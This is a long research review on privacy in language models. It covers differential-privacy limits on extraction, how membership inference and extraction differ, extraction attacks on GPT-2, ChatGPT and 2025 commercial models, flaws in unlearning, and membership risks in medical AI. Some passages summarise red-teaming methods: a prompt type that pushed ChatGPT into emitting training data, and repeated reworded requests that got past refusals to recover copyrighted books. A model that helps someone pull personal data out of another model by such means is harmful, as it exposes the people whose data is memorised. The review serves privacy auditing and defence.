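Epsilon (ε) sets the main limit, and delta (δ) is a small extra allowance that developers keep close to zero. With an epsilon of 5 and a delta of zero, adding Colin's email to the training data can multiply or divide the probability of any outcome by at most e⁵, or about 148. One such outcome is that the model prints 555-0142 when Colin's former partner asks for his number.

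Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, point out that the guarantee of differential privacy holds even against someone who knows every other record in the dataset. But it protects only what the developer counts as a record, usually a single document. If an email and a reply quoting it are separate records, the guarantee limits the effect of each one, but their combined effect can be much larger.

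### A raised probability and a high probability

Liu, Evans and Xiong argue that membership inference works when training on a text raises its probability well above its prior (the probability it would have had without that training), whereas extraction works when the final probability is high, whatever the prior was.

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on its emails, with these results:

| Text | Prior | Probability after training | Increase | Average attempts to extract |
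|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last line of a standard legal notice | 0.6 | 0.66 | 1.1 times | 1.5 |
| Colin's number | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 times | 10,000 |

The legal notice would be hard to detect with a membership test, because the model assigns it a high probability whether or not it was trained on it, but anyone with the preceding text could extract it. A membership test would easily detect Colin's number, but extracting it would be slow. Liu and colleagues found texts of both kinds when they fine-tuned GPT-2 on the Enron emails and used the original GPT-2 to estimate each text's prior probability.

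They then measured how well four membership scores tracked the probability of extraction in a fine-tuned GPT-2:

- **Loss** is lower when the model gives the whole text a higher probability.
- **MinK** looks only at the least probable tokens.
- **Zlib** adjusts the loss for how easily a standard program can compress the text.
- **Ref-Loss** compares the loss with that of another model.

Loss and MinK correlated more strongly with extraction than Zlib and Ref-Loss did. Liu and colleagues explain that Zlib and Ref-Loss correct for how predictable a text is, which brings them closer to measuring the increase over the prior. Ref-Loss was the best of the four at detecting training text but correlated most weakly with extraction. An evaluator who switches to a better membership test may therefore learn less about extraction.

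The result for loss is unsurprising, since loss and generation probability are both calculated from a text's token probabilities. The experiment also covers only one small model and one dataset. But it helps explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether the two risks go together, since some used loss and others used scores that correct for predictability.

Al Sahili and colleagues found something similar from the attacker's side. They gave GPT-Neo 1.3B the first 50 tokens of training passages, generated 20 continuations of each, and used various membership scores to pick out the true one. Most scores did about as well as choosing the most probable continuation, a few did slightly better, and some did worse.

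Noor and colleagues found with their planted secrets that even loss poorly predicts which individual secrets will leak. *Leak It* (2026) recommends that privacy audits report extraction for each document instead of an overall membership score, which can hide a few badly exposed people.

### Whether two upper bounds prove a separation

Liu and colleagues also set out to prove that neither kind of protection implies the other. With delta at zero, they compare two limits that follow from differential privacy. The first is on an attacker's advantage at telling which of two datasets the model trained on, where 0 means no better than guessing and 1 means always right:

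(e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1)

The second is on the chance of extracting a text with prior k:

e^ε / (e^ε − 1 + 1/k)

The second limit is higher than the first when k is above (e^ε − 1)/(3e^ε − 1), which is true for any ε if k is above 1/3. Liu and colleagues conclude that a model can resist the first attack without resisting extraction. When k is small, the first limit is higher, and they conclude the opposite.

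This comparison doesn't prove either claim, because an upper bound is only the most that a guarantee allows, and actual models may fall well below it. With an epsilon of 5 and a prior of 0.5, the two limits are 0.987 and 0.993, so neither rules out much. The two quantities also have different baselines. If epsilon is zero, the record has no effect on the model and the first limit is zero, but the second still equals the prior, k, because it includes lucky guesses.

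Still, the conclusion is right, and simple examples prove it. A model that never trained on any of Colin's emails may complete "Please do not hesitate to" with "contact me", exactly as he did. This text is extractable even though his emails had no influence on the model. Conversely, a program that prints only "yes" or "no" depending on whether Colin's email was in its training data reveals membership, but nobody could get his number from it.

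The first example works only because the text is easy to guess, so it doesn't show whether differential privacy can also fail to protect something harder to guess, like a phone number.

### How far differential privacy limits extraction

Che and colleagues answer this by separating the attacker, who doesn't know the secret, from the auditor, who planted it. The attacker can send the model any number of prompts but must then submit a fixed-length list of guesses, and succeeds if the secret is on the list.

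Let k be the prior guess probability, the chance that the best possible list would contain the secret without any help from the model. Che and colleagues prove that

chance of extraction ≤ 1 − f(k)

Under the privacy guarantee, the function f limits how well anyone can detect whether a given record was in the training data. A test with a false-alarm rate of α must have a missed-detection rate of at least f(α), so its detection rate is at most 1 − f(α).

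Differential privacy limits extraction because any extraction attack can also serve as a membership test. The auditor runs the attack and concludes that the model trained on Colin's email if his number is on the final list. If the model didn't train on the email, the number appears on the list with probability at most k, so the test's false-alarm rate is at most k. If the model did train on it, the test's detection rate equals the attack's success rate, which differential privacy limits to at most 1 − f(k).

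Membership inference is connected to extraction only through the best possible membership test at a very low false-alarm rate. For one guess at a seven-digit number, that rate is one in 10 million, and an evaluator would need many millions of non-members to measure it. The failure of one membership test sets no limit on extraction, because a better test might still succeed.

For a guarantee with epsilon alone, the bound is the smaller of two numbers:

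e^ε × k  and  1 − e^−ε × (1 − k)

The first follows from the definition, since success can be at most e^ε times as likely with the record as without it. The second applies the same rule to failure. Without the record, the attacker fails with probability at least 1 − k, so with the record they fail with probability at least e^−ε × (1 − k).

The table shows what an epsilon of 5 guarantees for Colin's number, depending on what the attacker knows and how many numbers they can try.

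| Attacker | Prior guess probability | Highest possible chance of extraction |
|---|---|---|
| Knows nothing, one guess | 1 in 10 million | 0.0015% |
| Knows it starts with 555, one guess | 1 in 10,000 | 1.5% |
| Knows it starts with 555, ten guesses | 1 in 1,000 | 15% |
| Knows it starts with 555, 100 guesses | 1 in 100 | 99.3% |

Differential privacy protects a secret very well against an attacker who would struggle to guess it, but hardly at all against one who could easily guess it without the model. We can therefore learn little about extraction from a reported epsilon unless we also know how hard the secret is to guess.

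A better proof could not lower these limits, because Che and colleagues construct an algorithm that satisfies the guarantee and leaks as much as the bound allows. The limits depend on what "differ in one record" means. The table assumes that one dataset has an extra record. If the guarantee instead covers replacing one record with another, the formula that Liu and colleagues use applies. The last figure then falls to 60%, 15% becomes 13%, and the others barely change.

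The guarantee weakens quickly when a secret appears in more than one record. If Colin's number appears in two records, an attacker with one guess and no other knowledge could have up to a 0.22% chance of getting it. With three records the limit is 33%, and with four it is 99.5%. Delta also matters for secrets that are hard to guess. A delta of one in 100,000 would raise the first figure in the table from 0.0015% to 0.0025%.

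Real training methods often leak much less than epsilon alone would allow. Kulynych and colleagues give the example of the 2020 US Census, which published its state-level data with an epsilon of 10.6. By a standard calculation from epsilon and delta, an attacker's chance of inferring a personal attribute could rise by more than 99 percentage points. Using the full function f for the Census's method, they lower that limit to 52 points. This more precise calculation also lets developers add less noise for the same level of risk, which raised accuracy from 52% to 70% in one text classification task.

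Noor and colleagues' experiments show the same gap between guarantee and practice. At an epsilon of 5, none of their secrets with 50 copies leaked. The bound would have allowed nearly all of them to leak, so the guarantee alone can't explain this result.

### How far it limits memorisation

Differential privacy also limits counterfactual memorisation, the average difference in a text's score between models trained with it and without it. For any score between 0 and 1, Che and colleagues prove that the difference is at most

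tanh(ε/2)

This is also the first limit in Liu and colleagues' proof. It is 0.05 when epsilon is 0.1, 0.46 when it is 1, and 0.987 when it is 5. By this measure, an epsilon of 5 allows a model to memorise Colin's email almost completely, but someone with a single blind guess still has almost no chance of getting his number.

Che and colleagues tested the formula's limit by fine-tuning a Pythia model with 410 million parameters at epsilons between 0.05 and 16, with up to eight copies of each secret. Counterfactual memorisation never exceeded 0.006, and they extracted nothing. The test was weak in most of the 28 settings because the limit was so high that almost any result would have satisfied it. Only eight settings had a limit low enough for the experiment to reveal a violation.

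### When a successful extraction disproves a privacy guarantee

Suppose a company claims that its model was trained with differential privacy at an epsilon of 5, and an auditor plants secrets in the training data and extracts 40% of them. Whether this disproves the claim depends on how easy the secrets were to guess. If they were random four-digit codes and the auditor had one guess at each, the guarantee allows a success rate of only 1.5%, so the claim is false. If the auditor chose each secret at random from a list of 100 common surnames, the guarantee allows up to 99.3%, so the result is consistent with the claim.

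Under Che and colleagues' general rule, an extraction audit counts against a claimed guarantee only if its success rate is higher than 1 − f(k). With a limited number of planted secrets, the auditor should use the lower confidence bound on the success rate. The auditor must also run the attack as an outsider would and use knowledge of the secret only to score the result, which rules out "repeat after me" prompts.

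In one of Che and colleagues' experiments, an algorithm with an epsilon of 1 leaked an easily guessed secret 41% of the time, within the 76% its differential privacy guarantee allowed. The same algorithm leaked a secret with 1,024 equally likely values only about 1% of the time. The attacker could make four guesses in both cases.

An auditor can easily overestimate how hard a planted secret is to guess by checking only that a language model gives the true secret a low probability. This is a mistake because k depends on the most likely guess, and the secret may come from a set in which one value is far more common than the rest. In one set of 240 planted secrets, Che and colleagues found 140 that seemed hard enough to guess when judged by their own probability but were too easy by the correct measure.

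They also tested how many secrets planted in a model with an epsilon of 4 could be recovered by guessing alone. They divided the secrets at a prior guess probability of about 1 in 545, below which the differential privacy guarantee keeps extraction under 10%. Guessing without the model recovered 32% of the secrets that were easier to guess than this and none of the 39 that were harder. The model itself leaked nothing in the same experiment, so an auditor who counted those guesses as extractions would have wrongly reported a serious leak.

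Membership inference is often better than an extraction test for checking whether a training algorithm provides the differential privacy it claims. Differential privacy directly limits how well anyone can detect whether a record was in the training data, so a membership test can disprove the claim even when the planted secret is easy to guess. However, membership inference is a poor measure of how much text an attacker could extract.

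### How a model can memorise a text that nobody can extract

Suppose that training on Colin's email teaches a model to narrow each digit of his number to four equally likely options, one of which is correct. The model does this even after a wrong digit, so its later predictions don't reveal the mistake. The probability of each correct digit rises from 0.1 to 0.25, so the full number becomes about 600 times more likely. An auditor who knows the number can easily see that the model has memorised something.

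His former partner can't use any of this. The model gives the same probability to 4⁷, or 16,384, different numbers, and nothing in it identifies the right one. More sampling would only produce more of these numbers. Even someone who could inspect every part of the model would have a 1 in 16,384 chance with each guess.

Che and colleagues produced this effect in the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, using training data they designed for the purpose. Each secret was one of 256 completions that the data made equally likely. A loss-based test perfectly separated the secrets from unseen text, but a list of 16 guesses contained the true secret only one time in 16, as expected by chance. Nobody has shown that ordinary training data produces the same pattern.

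Something similar often happens in ordinary training, where a long text becomes more likely but remains very unlikely. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 140 million parameters on about 7 million web documents. They also trained 128 reference models on random halves of a larger collection, to compare a document's loss in models that were and weren't trained on it. Of the 1,000 documents this test ranked most likely to be training data, 713 had been in the training set.

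Hayes and colleagues then computed the probability that the model would generate a 50-token suffix from each of the 713 documents. Even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. They conclude that membership inference and extraction pick up different signals of memorisation. Their data clearly shows that detecting a document doesn't imply being able to extract it. It is weaker evidence that the two risks are unrelated, because this small model saw each document only once and may have had hardly any extractable text.

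*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) states that successful extraction shows a text was in the training data, but that not every text in the training data can be extracted. The inference from extraction to membership still needs a matched comparison to support it.

Che and colleagues show the reverse failure, where a model can pass loss-based audits even though its content can still be recovered. This failure is more worrying for developers who rely on loss.

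### Whether a guessable text can leak

Che and colleagues' bound implies that a secret can be highly extractable from a model trained with differential privacy only if it was already fairly easy to guess. They argue that this explains Liu and colleagues' examples of models that satisfy differential privacy and still emit protected text. The bound doesn't fit those examples exactly, because Liu and colleagues count the queries needed to make a model emit a passage in any context, while Che and colleagues fix the context and limit the number of final guesses. But guessable text could also explain one of Liu and colleagues' experimental results.

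When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on the Enron emails with differential privacy, its training passages became harder to extract. Lowering epsilon further made little difference, especially for passages of ten tokens. They see this as a sign that differential privacy is the wrong defence against extraction. But many of the passages that could still be extracted may have been stock phrases, which a model can produce without training on those emails, whatever the value of epsilon. Their results for a model fine-tuned without differential privacy support this explanation, because training passages were generally only a little easier to extract than similar unseen ones.

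The two papers therefore disagree more about what counts as a leak than about the mathematics. Che and colleagues propose that a measure of memorisation should score anything a system could produce without the training data as zero. Liu and colleagues reply in effect that an easily guessed text can still deserve protection. Their example is a famous copyrighted book, which a company may not be free to reproduce even if many models could. They also mention contextual integrity, the principle that information should stay within the setting for which someone shared it.

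Many privacy researchers would agree with Che and colleagues about personal information. In *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues discuss a method that predicts people's ethnicity from their name and where they live. They compare it to learning that smoking causes cancer and applying this to an individual smoker. They don't consider this a privacy violation because the prediction, though it may be accurate, would be the same if that person's record had never been in the data.

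This argument is convincing when the model's guess comes from a general pattern. If a model completes Colin's email with "contact me", it has revealed nothing about him. The copyright example doesn't change that, because a publisher can object to a copy even if it discloses nothing.

This argument is less convincing when a text is "guessable" only because it appears elsewhere in the training data. Che and colleagues' definition of k assumes that the attacker knows all the other records. If Ruth's reply quotes Colin's number, k is 1 for his original email, and the bound treats the number as if it were not secret. But his former partner has never seen Ruth's reply, and would learn the number for the first time from the model. A developer can fix this by making the guarantee cover every record that contains Colin's number, but must find them all before training begins.

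## What attackers achieve without the training data

Privacy guarantees limit what an attacker could learn in principle. Researchers have tested what an attacker can learn in practice by attacking models without using the training text. Early attacks extracted very little compared with prefix tests.

### The attack on GPT-2

*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack on GPT-2, whose training data OpenAI had never released. The researchers had GPT-2 write 600,000 passages of 256 tokens each, some from an empty prompt and some from a few words of web text. They ranked the passages by six scores meant to pick out memorised text and selected 1,800 from near the top of the rankings. They then searched the web for each one by hand, and OpenAI checked the selection against the training data.

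The researchers identified 604 memorised passages. Of these, 46 were non-news passages that contained people's names, and 32 contained contact details, half of them for private individuals. They weren't looking for anyone in particular and took whatever the model produced.

Nasr and colleagues later reported that the attack on GPT-2 extracted 0.00001% of the training data. That figure looks too low, since 604 passages of 50 tokens would make up about 0.0003% of a 40 GB dataset. Both numbers are far below the roughly 1% that prefix tests found in other models. But the researchers who attacked GPT-2 checked only 0.3% of its output, so they may have missed a lot of memorised text.

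### Checking the output automatically

To measure how much such attacks recover, Nasr and colleagues attacked nine open models whose training data is public. They prompted each model with random five-token snippets of Wikipedia and generated a billion tokens from it. Then, in the only step an outsider could not have done, they searched an index of the training data for every 50-token string in the output.

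The table shows four of the nine models, including those with the lowest and highest results.

| Model | Parameters | Share of output copied from training data | Distinct 50-token strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | 1.3 billion | 0.16% | 365,479 |
| GPT-Neo | 6 billion | 0.22% | 591,475 |
| Pythia | 6.9 billion | 0.55% | 1,281,172 |
| RedPajama | 7 billion | 1.44% | 2,899,995 |

There are far fewer separate passages than strings in the last column, because the strings overlap. A copied passage of 100 tokens contains 51 different 50-token strings. The RedPajama model copied about 14 million tokens, which is only enough for about 290,000 strings that don't overlap.

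The results also depend on how much text the attacker generates, so a short attack can rank two models in the wrong order. When the researchers generated 500 times as much text from the largest GPT-Neo model, they found over 30 million distinct strings, and new ones were still appearing. A Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters revealed more than this GPT-Neo model at first, but it began repeating itself sooner and revealed less in total.

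Nasr and colleagues concluded that earlier attacks had mostly worked but that researchers had been unable to verify the results. Their evidence supports this, but the amount of text generated also affected the results. The earlier attack on GPT-2 generated about 150 million tokens. Nasr and colleagues generated a billion from the same model and found 165,628 distinct strings. Some of the increase came from the extra text, and some from counting overlapping strings.

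### How much the attack and the prefix test agree

The same researchers took 16,647 sequences from the Pile that an earlier team had used in a prefix test of the largest GPT-Neo model. They checked which of these also appeared in several hundred billion tokens of output from their own attack.

| | Prefix test succeeded | Prefix test failed |
|---|---|---|
| Attack produced the text | 1,799 | 618 |
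| Attack did not produce it | 3,211 | 11,019 |

The attack produced about 36% of the sequences that the prefix test found. The prefix test missed about a quarter of those that the attack produced, possibly because it used only greedy decoding. The prefix test found about twice as many sequences as the attack. Nasr and colleagues call the prefix test a "reasonably tight" measure of what an adversary can extract, and recommend that developers use it.

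The match is probably worse for most personal information. The model completed 30% of these sequences in the prefix test, compared with about 1% of training data in general, so the sample contained an unusual amount of memorised text. Heavily duplicated sequences were also easier to extract by either method. If Colin's email appears only once in the training data, the prefix test could still find his number, but an attacker sampling at random might never see it.

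### When an attacker needs to check

Even researchers find it difficult to check a model's outputs when its developer keeps the training data secret. Nasr and colleagues collected 9 TB of web text as a substitute for the secret data. Building the index and running the searches took three weeks on a machine with 1.4 TB of memory.

Using web text as a substitute for the training data also makes models harder to compare. Mistral 7B and Falcon 7B are similar in size and accuracy, but the researchers found 13 times as many distinct strings from Mistral. The web text may have resembled Mistral's training data more closely, although they doubted this could explain such a large difference.

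An attacker can also search the web, but a search can confirm only what is already public. If a hospital trains a model on patient records, an attacker can't use a web search to tell whether an output is a real record. Web searches therefore fail for the information that most needs protection, and studies that rely on them can't count leaks of unpublished text.

Many attackers don't need to know whether an output came from the training data. A spammer can write to every address a model produces and ignore the messages that bounce. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues, 2026) measured what such a person might collect. Given 5,000 prompts with no information about the people concerned, the largest GPT-Neo model produced 374 different email addresses that were in the Enron data, not counting strings that only looked like addresses.

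A scammer who phones strangers can use any number that somebody answers, even one the model made up. An evaluator would count that made-up number as a failed extraction.

When the attacker wants a fact about a particular person, checking matters more and finding the right prompt is harder. *Private Memorization Editing* (2025) distinguishes an attacker who has some of the training material from one who knows little more than the person's name. Prompts taken from memorised text extract more personal details than prompts built around a name. Colin's former partner has only his name, and would also have to work out which of the resulting numbers was Colin's.

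### A chatbot that seemed not to leak

The chat models that most people use can look much safer than they are. Nasr and colleagues first tried ordinary prompts on the 2023 version of ChatGPT. Only 0.02% of its output matched their web text, compared with 0.85% for a related OpenAI model not trained for conversation. By this measure, ChatGPT seemed about 50 times more private than earlier models.

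The researchers then found a type of prompt that made ChatGPT stop behaving like a chatbot and produce training data about 150 times as often as it normally did. For about $200, they recovered more than 10,000 different training examples, the longest over 4,000 characters. They estimated that they could have recovered far more with a larger budget. The method didn't work on the other commercial models they tested. They gave OpenAI 90 days to respond before publishing the method.

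The researchers also looked for personal information in 15,000 of the chatbot's outputs. When an output seemed to contain some, they found it in their web text 85.8% of the time. An attacker could therefore trust most of these details without checking them. The figure may be too high for short items, because a seven-digit number could easily appear in 9 TB of text by chance. It also doesn't show that an attacker could have obtained a particular person's details by asking for them.

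It was harder to tell whether a whole passage was memorised. The model produced over 93% of the memorised strings only once, so looking for repeated outputs would not have helped. The researchers selected outputs using the Zlib membership score, which requires no training data, and found about 30% of them when they searched the web by hand. They describe this as high precision, but an attacker relying on the score would be wrong about 70% of the time.

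Other people came across the same weakness in August 2023, about a month after Nasr and colleagues did. According to Nasr and colleagues, these people didn't realise that the strange output was training data. The researchers hadn't realised it at first either.

A prefix test would have missed most of the text the chatbot had memorised. The researchers took the 1,000 longest texts they had extracted from the chatbot and gave it the true beginning of each. It completed only 3.5% of them exactly, while a related model that was not trained for conversation completed 75%. Knowing the true prefix normally makes extraction easier, but this chatbot had been trained not to continue other people's text, so the test made it look safe. Evaluators measuring what such a model has memorised should also test the base model.

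### Commercial models in 2025

Companies have strengthened their safeguards since 2023. *Extracting books from production language models* tested four commercial models in August and September 2025, mainly with books that an open model was known to have memorised. The researchers gave each model the opening words of a book, asked it to continue, and then kept asking for more. Two models complied immediately, but the researchers had to alter their request many times to get past the safeguards of the other two.

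The table shows each model's best result on the first *Harry Potter* book, counting only long passages that match the original almost word for word.

| Model | Attempts needed to get past safeguards | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None needed | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | None needed | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. The researchers used different settings for each model and warn against treating the results as a ranking. Most of their experiments with eleven copyrighted books recovered 10% or less of the text. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's app when they published in January 2026, but the method still worked on some of the other systems in December 2025.

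These results show that a commercial model can memorise long texts and output them despite its safeguards, but they are much weaker evidence about personal information. A famous book probably appears in the training data many times, in whole or in part, and anyone can look up its first sentence. The researchers also used the real text to decide when an attempt had succeeded. An outsider with no copy of *Harry Potter* could probably still tell that the model was reciting a novel, but someone looking for Colin's email wouldn't know its opening words or be able to recognise the rest.

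### Models trained to forget

A developer who learns that a model has memorised Colin's number may find it too expensive to retrain the model from scratch without his email. The developer can instead try unlearning, which alters the existing model, usually through a little more training, so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on the email. An extraction test may then fail to extract the number even though it is still in the model.

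In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft tested an attack that requires no access to a model's internal parameters, or weights. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on facts about 200 invented authors, then used four unlearning methods to make it forget two of those authors. They asked each resulting model 40 questions about the two authors in eight different styles, and had another language model reword the questions that failed.

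Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) reports that between 72.8% and 84.3% of responses leaked the forgotten facts, depending on the unlearning method, compared with 87.5% without any unlearning. It presents this as a gap between information that looks forgotten and information that resists recovery.

The percentages are probably too high. A language model with access to the correct answers scored each response, and any score above 0.2 out of 1 counted as a leak. In one case, the correct answer was that an author's father was a florist and his mother a game developer. The unlearned model said they were an architect and a journalist, and its answer still scored 0.739. One of the researchers reviewed ten responses and agreed with the automatic verdict on seven.

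Some of the facts were also easy to guess. The paper's main example of a recovered fact is that an author called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City. Gupta and colleagues don't report how often a model that had never trained on these authors would have produced the same facts, so we can't tell how much of the 84.3% was memorized. Some of it clearly was, since one unlearned model reproduced a long sentence about an author's parents word for word.

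*On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Hu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) makes the missing comparison and also examines what someone can do with a model's weights. The researchers trained two models on invented details of 400 people, including postcodes and social insurance numbers, then applied five unlearning methods.

Several of these methods make the correct answer less likely, which can itself reveal the answer. Suppose a developer trains a model to stop printing the phone number 555-0142. In each position, the model may give the correct digit a much lower probability than the other nine. Anyone who can see all ten probabilities could then recover the number by picking the least likely digit each time.

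One unlearning method produced a model that answered questions about postcodes with nonsense and got a perfect score for forgetting on the standard test. Hu and colleagues still recovered up to 97% of the postcodes by choosing the least likely letter or digit in each position. The same procedure did no better than chance on a model that had never been trained on the postcodes, so the information must have come from the original training. However, the postcode test covered only five people.

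Another method trained the model to answer "I don't know", but the correct details often remained the most likely option once the researchers ruled out answers in the wrong format. A third method, negative preference optimization, protected the details better when the researchers picked the most likely letter or digit in each position, though a wider search still came closer to the true postcodes than random guessing did.

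Hu and colleagues describe their procedure as an audit. The auditor knows which questions the developer wanted the model to forget, how the answers were worded and which unlearning method the developer used. An outsider who downloaded the model might not know the method, but could get two candidates for Colin's number by trying both the most likely and the least likely digits. The outsider would still need to know that the model had once learned the number.

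Unlearning, which trains a model to forget specific data, may help attackers recover that data. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) shows that someone who can only exchange text with a model, and has some of the data it was meant to keep, can reconstruct the questions it was trained to forget. The model's refusals help to identify those questions. A person who asks a company to delete their details could therefore become easier to single out.

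Anthropic found a similar problem with hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026) reports that 14 of 23 unlearned models still gave the correct answer the highest probability on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. A developer who releases a model's weights should therefore not treat a failed extraction test after unlearning as proof that the information is gone.

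### Whether anyone has done this maliciously

Researchers attacked GPT-2, ChatGPT and the commercial models of 2025, and reported their findings to the companies. Their work shows that extraction is possible and sometimes cheap, but it does not show that criminals are doing it.

A lack of publicly known cases would be weak evidence that nobody is extracting personal data from language models. If a scammer got someone's phone number from a chatbot, the victim would only receive a call. They would have no reason to suspect that the number came from a language model, since it could equally have come from a stolen customer list or a friend's address book. The company running the chatbot might have a record of the conversation, but it would have to notice that the number was real. With a downloaded model, there may be no record outside the attacker's own computer. The people who came across ChatGPT's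 weakness by accident in 2023 posted about it publicly, but even they didn't recognise the output as training data.

Another, more reassuring explanation for a lack of cases is that a criminal who wants thousands of phone numbers may find it easier to buy a stolen list, which comes with names attached and fewer invented entries. Extraction would be more attractive if the model had trained on something unavailable elsewhere, such as a company's internal emails.

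Models can also leak training data when nobody is trying to extract it. Carlini and colleagues found at least one memorised training text among 1,000 samples that OpenAI had published to show what GPT-3 could write.

Developers could look for malicious extraction by planting invented email addresses in the training data, each with a working inbox and published nowhere else, and watching for messages. If an extraction test showed that the model readily produced these addresses, but the inboxes stayed empty for years, that would be some evidence that nobody was harvesting addresses from the model. It would reveal less about attackers like Colin's former partner, who want only one person's number.

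## From a reproduced string to harm to a person

An extraction test counts reproduced strings, but most strings in a training set have nothing to do with anyone's privacy. Suppose two models are tested on the same 100,000 passages. The first reproduces 1,000 passages, all from software licences, and the second reproduces one, from a letter that gives a named patient's diagnosis. The first model's extraction rate is 1,000 times higher, but only the second model reveals private information about a person.

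The same problem arises with medical data, where every record is about a person. Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, tested a model that continues patient records made up of codes for diagnoses, drugs and laboratory tests. They compared its output with the records of 3,000 patients from its training data. The closest matches were short records of mostly routine laboratory results, usually normal ones. Ranking patients by how accurately the model reconstructed their records would therefore have put some of the least revealing records at the top.

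The extraction rate also depends heavily on the type of text. In *Leak It*, Victor Maricato gave Pythia 2.8B the beginnings of documents and measured how much of the rest appeared in its samples. The model recovered at least half of the continuation for 18% of training documents, compared with 4% of similar documents it had not trained on. Almost all of this difference came from code on GitHub, where the figures were 67% and 11%. For Wikipedia articles, web pages and scientific papers, the average amount recovered differed by less than two percentage points between training documents and unseen ones. An evaluator could therefore raise or lower this model's score by changing how much code the test included.

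### Testing for email addresses and phone numbers

Maricato also tested directly for personal details, using 500 documents from the Pile, 300 with an email address and 200 with a phone number. For each document, Maricato gave the model the text immediately before the address or number, drew 32 samples, and checked whether any contained that exact address or number.

Some email addresses are so common that a model may produce them in almost any context. For example, thousands of files may contain the same software project's support address. To exclude these, Maricato repeated the test with an unrelated prefix. A document counted as a leak only if the model produced the address or number after the true prefix but not after the unrelated one. Pythia 6.9B reproduced 26.7% of the email addresses after their true prefixes, and 21.3% counted as leaks.

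Including phone numbers, 83 of the 500 documents leaked. The table compares the smallest and largest models.

| Model | All documents (500) | Code, markup or configuration (95) | Prose (405) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 5.6% | 12.6% | 4.0% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 16.6% | 35.8% | 12.1% |

The two models in between leaked 8.4% and 12.8%. Given the unrelated prefixes, models of every size produced the right address or number for about 6% of documents, so larger models were not simply more inclined to produce common addresses.

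Code leaked at about three times the rate of prose, but there was much more prose, so prose accounted for 49 of the 83 leaks. A developer who looked only at whole continuations might have concluded that prose was safe.

Like Tiwari and colleagues' comparison of prefixes, this control can't filter out text that is predictable from its own prefix. If a document gives a woman's full name and employer just before her email address, a model that has never seen the address might guess it, and the test would count the guess as a leak. The control would also miss cases where the address already appeared in the prefix and the model copied it.

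Maricato argues that a model can't reproduce an identifier from a document it hasn't seen by chance. The argument is more convincing for phone numbers, 9.5% of which leaked, than for email addresses. A matched comparison with documents from outside the training data would show how many addresses the model can guess. Without one, 16.6% is probably too high an estimate of the share of identifiers the model had memorised.

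Removing duplicate documents from the training data did not noticeably help. A version of Pythia 2.8B trained on a deduplicated Pile leaked 14.0%, compared with 12.8% for the ordinary version, a difference that could be due to chance. The test was too small to detect an improvement of a few percentage points. The deduplicated model also trained on its smaller dataset about one and a half times, which may have cancelled out some of the benefit. Still, a developer shouldn't assume that deduplication protects individual addresses.

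### Averages that hide the people most at risk

Membership scores on the same kind of data were much more reassuring. Maricato tested whether sampling from a model could help distinguish the Pile's training documents from those in its official test set, which come from the same sources. A simple classifier using only the documents, without the language model, scored 0.646, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Adding the strongest sampling score raised this by only 0.009, an increase indistinguishable from zero.

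An average like this can hide a few people who are completely exposed. Suppose a membership test always ranks 10 of a hospital's 1,000 patients above people who were not in the training data, and does no better than guessing for the other 990. Its overall score is

0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505

An auditor who saw only this number would conclude that the model was safe, although anyone running the test could identify those ten patients.

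Knolle, Menten and colleagues found a similar pattern in models that classify health data, for instance by deciding whether an X-ray shows pneumonia (*Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, 2026). According to Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*, earlier studies had averaged over all patients and found that membership inference did no better than chance. Knolle and colleagues instead measured the risk to each patient in seven datasets, including one of 21,799 electrocardiograms and another of 377,110 chest X-rays. TUM's *Attackers can extract information about individual patients from AI models* (2026) reports that the attacks failed for a large proportion of the data but linked some patients to a model with almost 100% certainty.

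In these attacks, someone who already has a patient's data enters it into the model and compares the confidence of the model's answer with that of another model that never trained on that patient. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ ставит диагнозы, а заодно сдаёт пациентов*, reports that the attacker may need only part of a blood test or electrocardiogram. Patients from groups with little data in the training set were more likely to be among the most exposed, and the number of patients at high risk grew with model size.

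A classifier doesn't write text, so there is no string to extract, but membership in its training data can by itself reveal something sensitive. Ntumba, writing for Imperial College London, describes a model that uses routine blood tests to predict whether immunotherapy will work against a patient's cancer. A patient's presence in the training data suggests that they have cancer, even if their blood test doesn't show it. In a hypothetical example from Knolle, quoted by TUM, an insurer learns about the cancer years after the patient has recovered and charges a higher premium. If the model had been trained on a broad sample of the population, membership would reveal very little.

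Likewise, a language model trained only on letters from a cancer clinic might reveal who the patients were without ever reproducing a line of any letter.

People with predictable habits can be more at risk than people who behave unusually. In *Secrets Everywhere*, Kouam, Boyadzhiev and Rieck (2026) trained models to predict where a person will go next, using three-day records of people's movements in Shanghai, Shenzhen and a Japanese city. They measured memorisation by comparing the probability the model gave each person's route with the probabilities it gave similar routes it had not seen. The models tended to memorise people with repetitive routines more strongly than people who often went somewhere new.

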